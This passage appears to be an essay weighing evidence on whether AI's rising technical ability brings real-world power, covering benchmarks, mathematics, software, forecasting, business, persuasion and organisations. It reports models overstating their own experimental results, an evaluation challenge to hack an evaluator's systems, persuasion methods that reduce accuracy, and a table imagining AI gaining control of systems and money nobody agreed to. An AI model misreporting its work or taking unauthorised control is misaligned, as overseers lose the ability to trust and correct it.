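Some evidence suggests that technologists' experience could mislead them about how much intelligence matters elsewhere. Test scores seem to predict performance unusually well in programming, so programmers may see ability rewarded more reliably than people in most other jobs do. But Kelly, Fukuyama and Cegłowski rely on their impressions of the people they describe. A survey could test the idea by asking programmers, managers and politicians how strongly intelligence correlates with income or leadership, and comparing their guesses with the measured figures. If programmers guessed much too high and the others didn't, that would be real support for the idea.

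The people involved don't divide neatly by profession. Barak, Edelman, Narayanan and Kapoor are all computer scientists, and Cegłowski is a programmer. The same kind of explanation can also be applied to the sceptics. Fukuyama, who has spent his career studying political institutions, concludes that they are the main obstacle. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

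Even if the charge of bias is correct, it weakens only the evidence from researchers' opinions. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that superhuman technical ability would bring an AI system great power. If researchers would believe this 90 percent of the time when it is true and 30 percent of the time when it is false, learning that a researcher believes it should raise your estimate to 43 percent. If their profession makes them believe it 80 percent of the time even when it is false, your estimate should rise only to 22 percent. Bias this strong makes their opinion nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't push the estimate below 20 percent or affect the quality of their arguments.

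Cegłowski's talk opens with a case in which the inside view was the right one. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They understood the relevant laws of physics fairly well, so they could settle the question by calculating that the margin of safety was satisfactory. An outsider could have dismissed the worry as the fantasy of people obsessed with nuclear reactions. No comparable calculation exists for AI and power, so it is tempting to judge the people raising the concern instead.

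### What each side should expect to see

The sceptics and their critics both expect AI to make great progress in science, mathematics and engineering, so progress there can't show who is right. The table lists observations that could. The sceptics' predictions about forecasting and persuasion come from Narayanan and Kapoor, and those about long-term decisions come from Barak and Edelman. Most of the critics' predictions follow from their arguments, but the critics haven't formally stated them.

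| What to observe | If the sceptics are right | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Political forecasting | Trained teams with simple tools keep up with AI | AI pulls ahead, though perhaps not by much |
| Persuading people to act against their own interests | AI does no better than skilled people | AI does clearly better |
| Decisions that take years to pay off | AI's advantage shrinks as the delay grows | AI keeps much of its advantage |
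| Companies whose human heads can overrule AI | They do as well as companies run by AI | They fall behind, as human partners did in chess |
| Withdrawing an AI system's budget or access | Organisations can do it and sometimes do | It becomes too costly, so they stop trying |
| Computer systems and money that AI controls | Only what people have given it | Also things that nobody agreed to |

Laws and company rules reserve many powerful positions for people, so the absence of AI ministers and directors is weak evidence about what AI could do in those jobs. Better evidence would be how often people in such positions reject an AI system's advice, and whether they turn out to be right. Patel's prediction is also hard to distinguish from the critics' at first, because a successful automated firm would look much the same whether it was winning through lower costs or better strategy.

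A retail chain could test how well AI manages by randomly assigning each of its stores to a human manager, a human manager with an AI adviser, or an AI manager. Barak and Edelman would expect AI to help with stock and prices within weeks, but they would also expect the stores with human managers and AI advisers to do at least about as well as the AI-run stores after several years. If the AI-run stores' lead was still growing by then, sceptics like them would have to explain why they expected a different result in a larger company.

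## How rising AI ability shows up in different kinds of work

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics and programming, which fits the idea that machines will follow the human pattern. But an AI system can do badly at a kind of work for reasons other than a lack of ability. Its developer may not have trained it for that work, perhaps because nobody can score the results quickly, or nobody may have given it the access or authority to act. Developers can sometimes fix missing training within months, but authority depends on other people.

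### A general factor in benchmark scores

Developers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that a computer can usually mark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as people do on mental tests. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed leaderboard scores, including those of 1,232 models on one leaderboard, and found that one factor accounted for 85 percent of the variation. The equivalent factor in people, g, accounts for roughly half. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) also found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Larger models tended to score higher on it.

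The 85 percent doesn't show that intelligence is more general in machines than in people, because a leaderboard mixes very weak models with very strong ones. Suppose that among models of similar size, general ability and test-specific skills contribute equally to the variation in scores. Any two tests then correlate at 0.5. Adding much smaller and much larger models might triple the SD of general ability while leaving the variation in test-specific skills unchanged. The correlation would then rise to 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9, which is the reverse of range restriction. The tests also had a lot in common, since none required a model to sell anything or win an argument.

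Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report by a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a better idea of how far gains spread. To combine several mathematics benchmarks, the group assumed that each model has a single ability θ, and that

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability is 2 units above the difficulty answers correctly 88 percent of the time. (An index built this way takes a single ability for granted, so it can't show that one exists.)

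Epoch AI compared the mathematics index with three other measures. Progress had sped up on three of the four, and it was two to three times as fast among "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained their models for such conditions, but it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data and could have missed a change. Since WeirdML is also a programming test, fast progress on some technical tasks doesn't guarantee it on others.

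Comparing the size of the gains in different fields is harder still. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that AI ability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which means the same amount everywhere on the scale. Benchmarks can rank models, but Lewis argues that they can't show how much better one is than another. So nobody can say that AI has improved three times as much in mathematics as in management. We can still ask how AI compares with skilled people in each field.

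### Mathematics

In mathematics, AI now solves famous problems that the best mathematicians could not. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results by AI or by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these problems, on November 20, 2026.

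In October 2026 OpenAI released its model's results on 372 open math problems, out of about 4,000 the model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it tried. But each result took only about three hours of ordinary computing, at a very roughly estimated cost of $100 to $1,000, and no mathematician could attempt 4,000 problems across so many areas.

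AI seems to be good at more than finding counterexamples, the odd examples that disprove a claim. Only 21 percent of OpenAI's results were counterexamples. djbinder found a similar share, a fifth, among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Mathematics suits AI in nearly every respect. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts. The model can write a proof without anyone's approval, and it needs no laboratory, staff or customers to do so. The results show that AI can be extremely able at technical work, but they come from the field with the fewest obstacles besides the difficulty of the work itself.

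### Software and AI research

The best-known measure of AI's progress in software comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

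Two re-analyses of earlier METR data suggest that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, that is only about four months of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

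AI does much worse on the work that AI companies give it. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those for writing code that serves models to users. AI's performance therefore varies widely within technical work.

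Naam (2026) used such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasters badly overestimate AI. At an 80 percent success rate, METR's chart implies a task length 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the in-house task lengths are only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

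The choice of 80 percent probably makes the gap look larger than it is. OpenAI's 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50 percent time horizon of roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Some of the tasks employees assign may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If one in four is impossible, no agent can reach 80 percent. OpenAI's employees also know their own code, so they may get more done in two hours than an outsider would.

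Even so, a tenfold gap is large, and much of it seems to exist because benchmark tasks are easier to score. A benchmark task needs a clear goal and an automatic check, and ordinary assignments often have neither. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's attempt to study work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

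AI models are also improving at tasks that require judgment. METR rated designs by recent models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks to estimate the rate of improvement, and people can judge such work differently.

AI models can fail at technical work even when they can score their results. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. They spent thousands of dollars on experiments to measure how well their ideas worked. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

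This looks more like a lack of ability. AI companies have a strong reason to want models that improve training, and the models had a clear score to aim at. The models may have been poor at choosing which ideas to pursue, though a larger budget for experiments might have helped. But one task with a few models is a small sample, and the same kind of system has produced original proofs.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks, but were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an adversary would do. The evidence included eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. If this weakness persists, it supports Patel's view that technical ability can be well ahead of the skills that bring power. But it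 may not persist, because developers can train agents against one another in simulated contests, as they did with chess programs.

### Forecasting

Forecasting depends on judgment about politics and business, but each question eventually gets a clear answer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, competes with a team of ten professional forecasters. For a question with fixed options, the score is

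100 × ln(p / q)

where p is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and q is the probability that the professionals gave to it. A score of −20 means the professionals gave the true outcome about 22 percent more probability than the bots did.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
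| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls the latest difference between the two teams far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points, so either team could still have a modest advantage. But the results rule out a gap as large as the 20 points of a year earlier.

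People did slightly better against the bots in the individual results. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Using more bots did not mean better forecasts, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

AI may have caught up with human forecasters without acquiring human-like judgment. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, suggests in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that people often use judgment because proper analysis would take too long. In half an hour, an AI agent can do research that would take de Neufville a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Some of its remaining errors come from a lack of access to web pages rather than a lack of ability.

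So far, the Metaculus results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not clearly beat trained people at political forecasting. They fit equally well with AI continuing to improve past the human level. If the bots reach that level and stay there for several seasons while they keep improving at mathematics, a limit near the level of the best human teams will look much more likely.

An AI system that forecasts well can also make money directly, without anyone hiring it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Such stories are weak evidence of the typical result, since people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. Markets also become harder to beat as more traders use the same tools.

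### Running a business

In early tests of running a business, AI models were often competent but sometimes made strange mistakes. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. The models had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But even the best models sometimes lost track of deliveries or went off on a tangent and never recovered, and these breakdowns did not seem to come from running out of memory. A chief executive who had such breakdowns would soon lose the job, even if they usually performed well.

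Anthropic and the company Andon Labs then had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment, Project Vend, ran for about a month in spring 2025, and the shop lost money. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let employees talk it into discounts. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to please customers. More intelligence wouldn't necessarily fix a problem that comes from training for a different job.

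In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit. Requiring Claude to follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped a great deal, but people could still manipulate it. These models are now well behind the best ones, so their mistakes are poor evidence of what AI can do in late 2026. METR's finding that agents are weak at predicting adversaries suggests that manipulation was still a problem in June.

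Running a shop also gives fast feedback on sales, so it tests only part of what a chief executive does. Running a vending machine does not involve dealing with a board or rival managers, or making ten-year investments. Even if a model ran one perfectly, that would not answer the question Barak and Edelman raise about long-term strategy.

Negotiation matters more for power, and an AI's general ability shows no simple link with how well it negotiates. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. Warm agents tended to do better overall, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share, so instructions can make a difference. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found large differences in the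 deals that different models got for the people they represented, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. Among people, test scores predict negotiation success only weakly, but neither experiment gives an equivalent figure for AI.

### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), is the clearest test of whether general ability carries over to a political skill. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The experiments measured how far people's agreement with a statement moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

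Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o released several months apart differed by about 3.5 points. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, matching that difference through scale would take about 160 times as much computing power.

Training AI models to persuade made them up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. With this training, a small model that can run on an ordinary computer became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

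These results suggest that persuasion depends less on general ability than mathematics does, but that this gives little protection against persuasive AI. Developers can train a model to be persuasive because changes of opinion are easy to measure. The researchers did it by asking people for their opinions before and after the conversation. If AI companies have put less effort into persuasion than into code, part of the difference between the two fields comes from that choice.

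AI can also beat people at persuasion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them toward right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed more answers than human persuaders who were paid for success, even when wrong answers cost the participants money. This is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would have no such advantage over trained people, but it doesn't refute it, because the human persuaders were not professionals and the sums were small.

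Participants in both experiments had also agreed to the conversation. Someone who wants to win an election first has to get voters' attention, and many voters would ignore or distrust a chatbot. A party or a social media company could reach voters more easily than an AI system on its own.

### Effects inside organisations

AI's ability should have its largest effects in organisations that let AI do much of their work, most obviously AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. Before publication, Anthropic removed most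 of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the figure.

A doubling is a lot for a research company but far less than the growth in the agents' time horizon. People still choose and review much of the work, and experiments take computing time however good the ideas are. The failed attempt to invent a training method suggests another limit, though both models in that attempt dated from before October.

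Security research shows a similar gap between AI's discoveries and their effects. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that the number of known software vulnerabilities has risen. For two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, most of the extra reports in 2026 credit AI. Databases of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly. This may be because many of the new flaws are minor, because companies fix them in time or because attackers have enough old ones to use, but the counts can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

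In most companies, the effect is hard to see. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same as before. If ability were the main obstacle, that share would probably have risen as the models rapidly improved. Even with a better model, companies still have to give AI access to their data and systems, reorganise people's jobs and decide which actions need approval.

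The survey shows how many companies profited from AI, but not how much. If AI had raised profits by 0.1 percent at those companies one year and by 5 percent the next, the share would still be 37 percent. AI can also be useful without raising profits at all. When every company in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition forces them to pass much of the saving on to customers, and each company may have to keep using AI just to stay in business.
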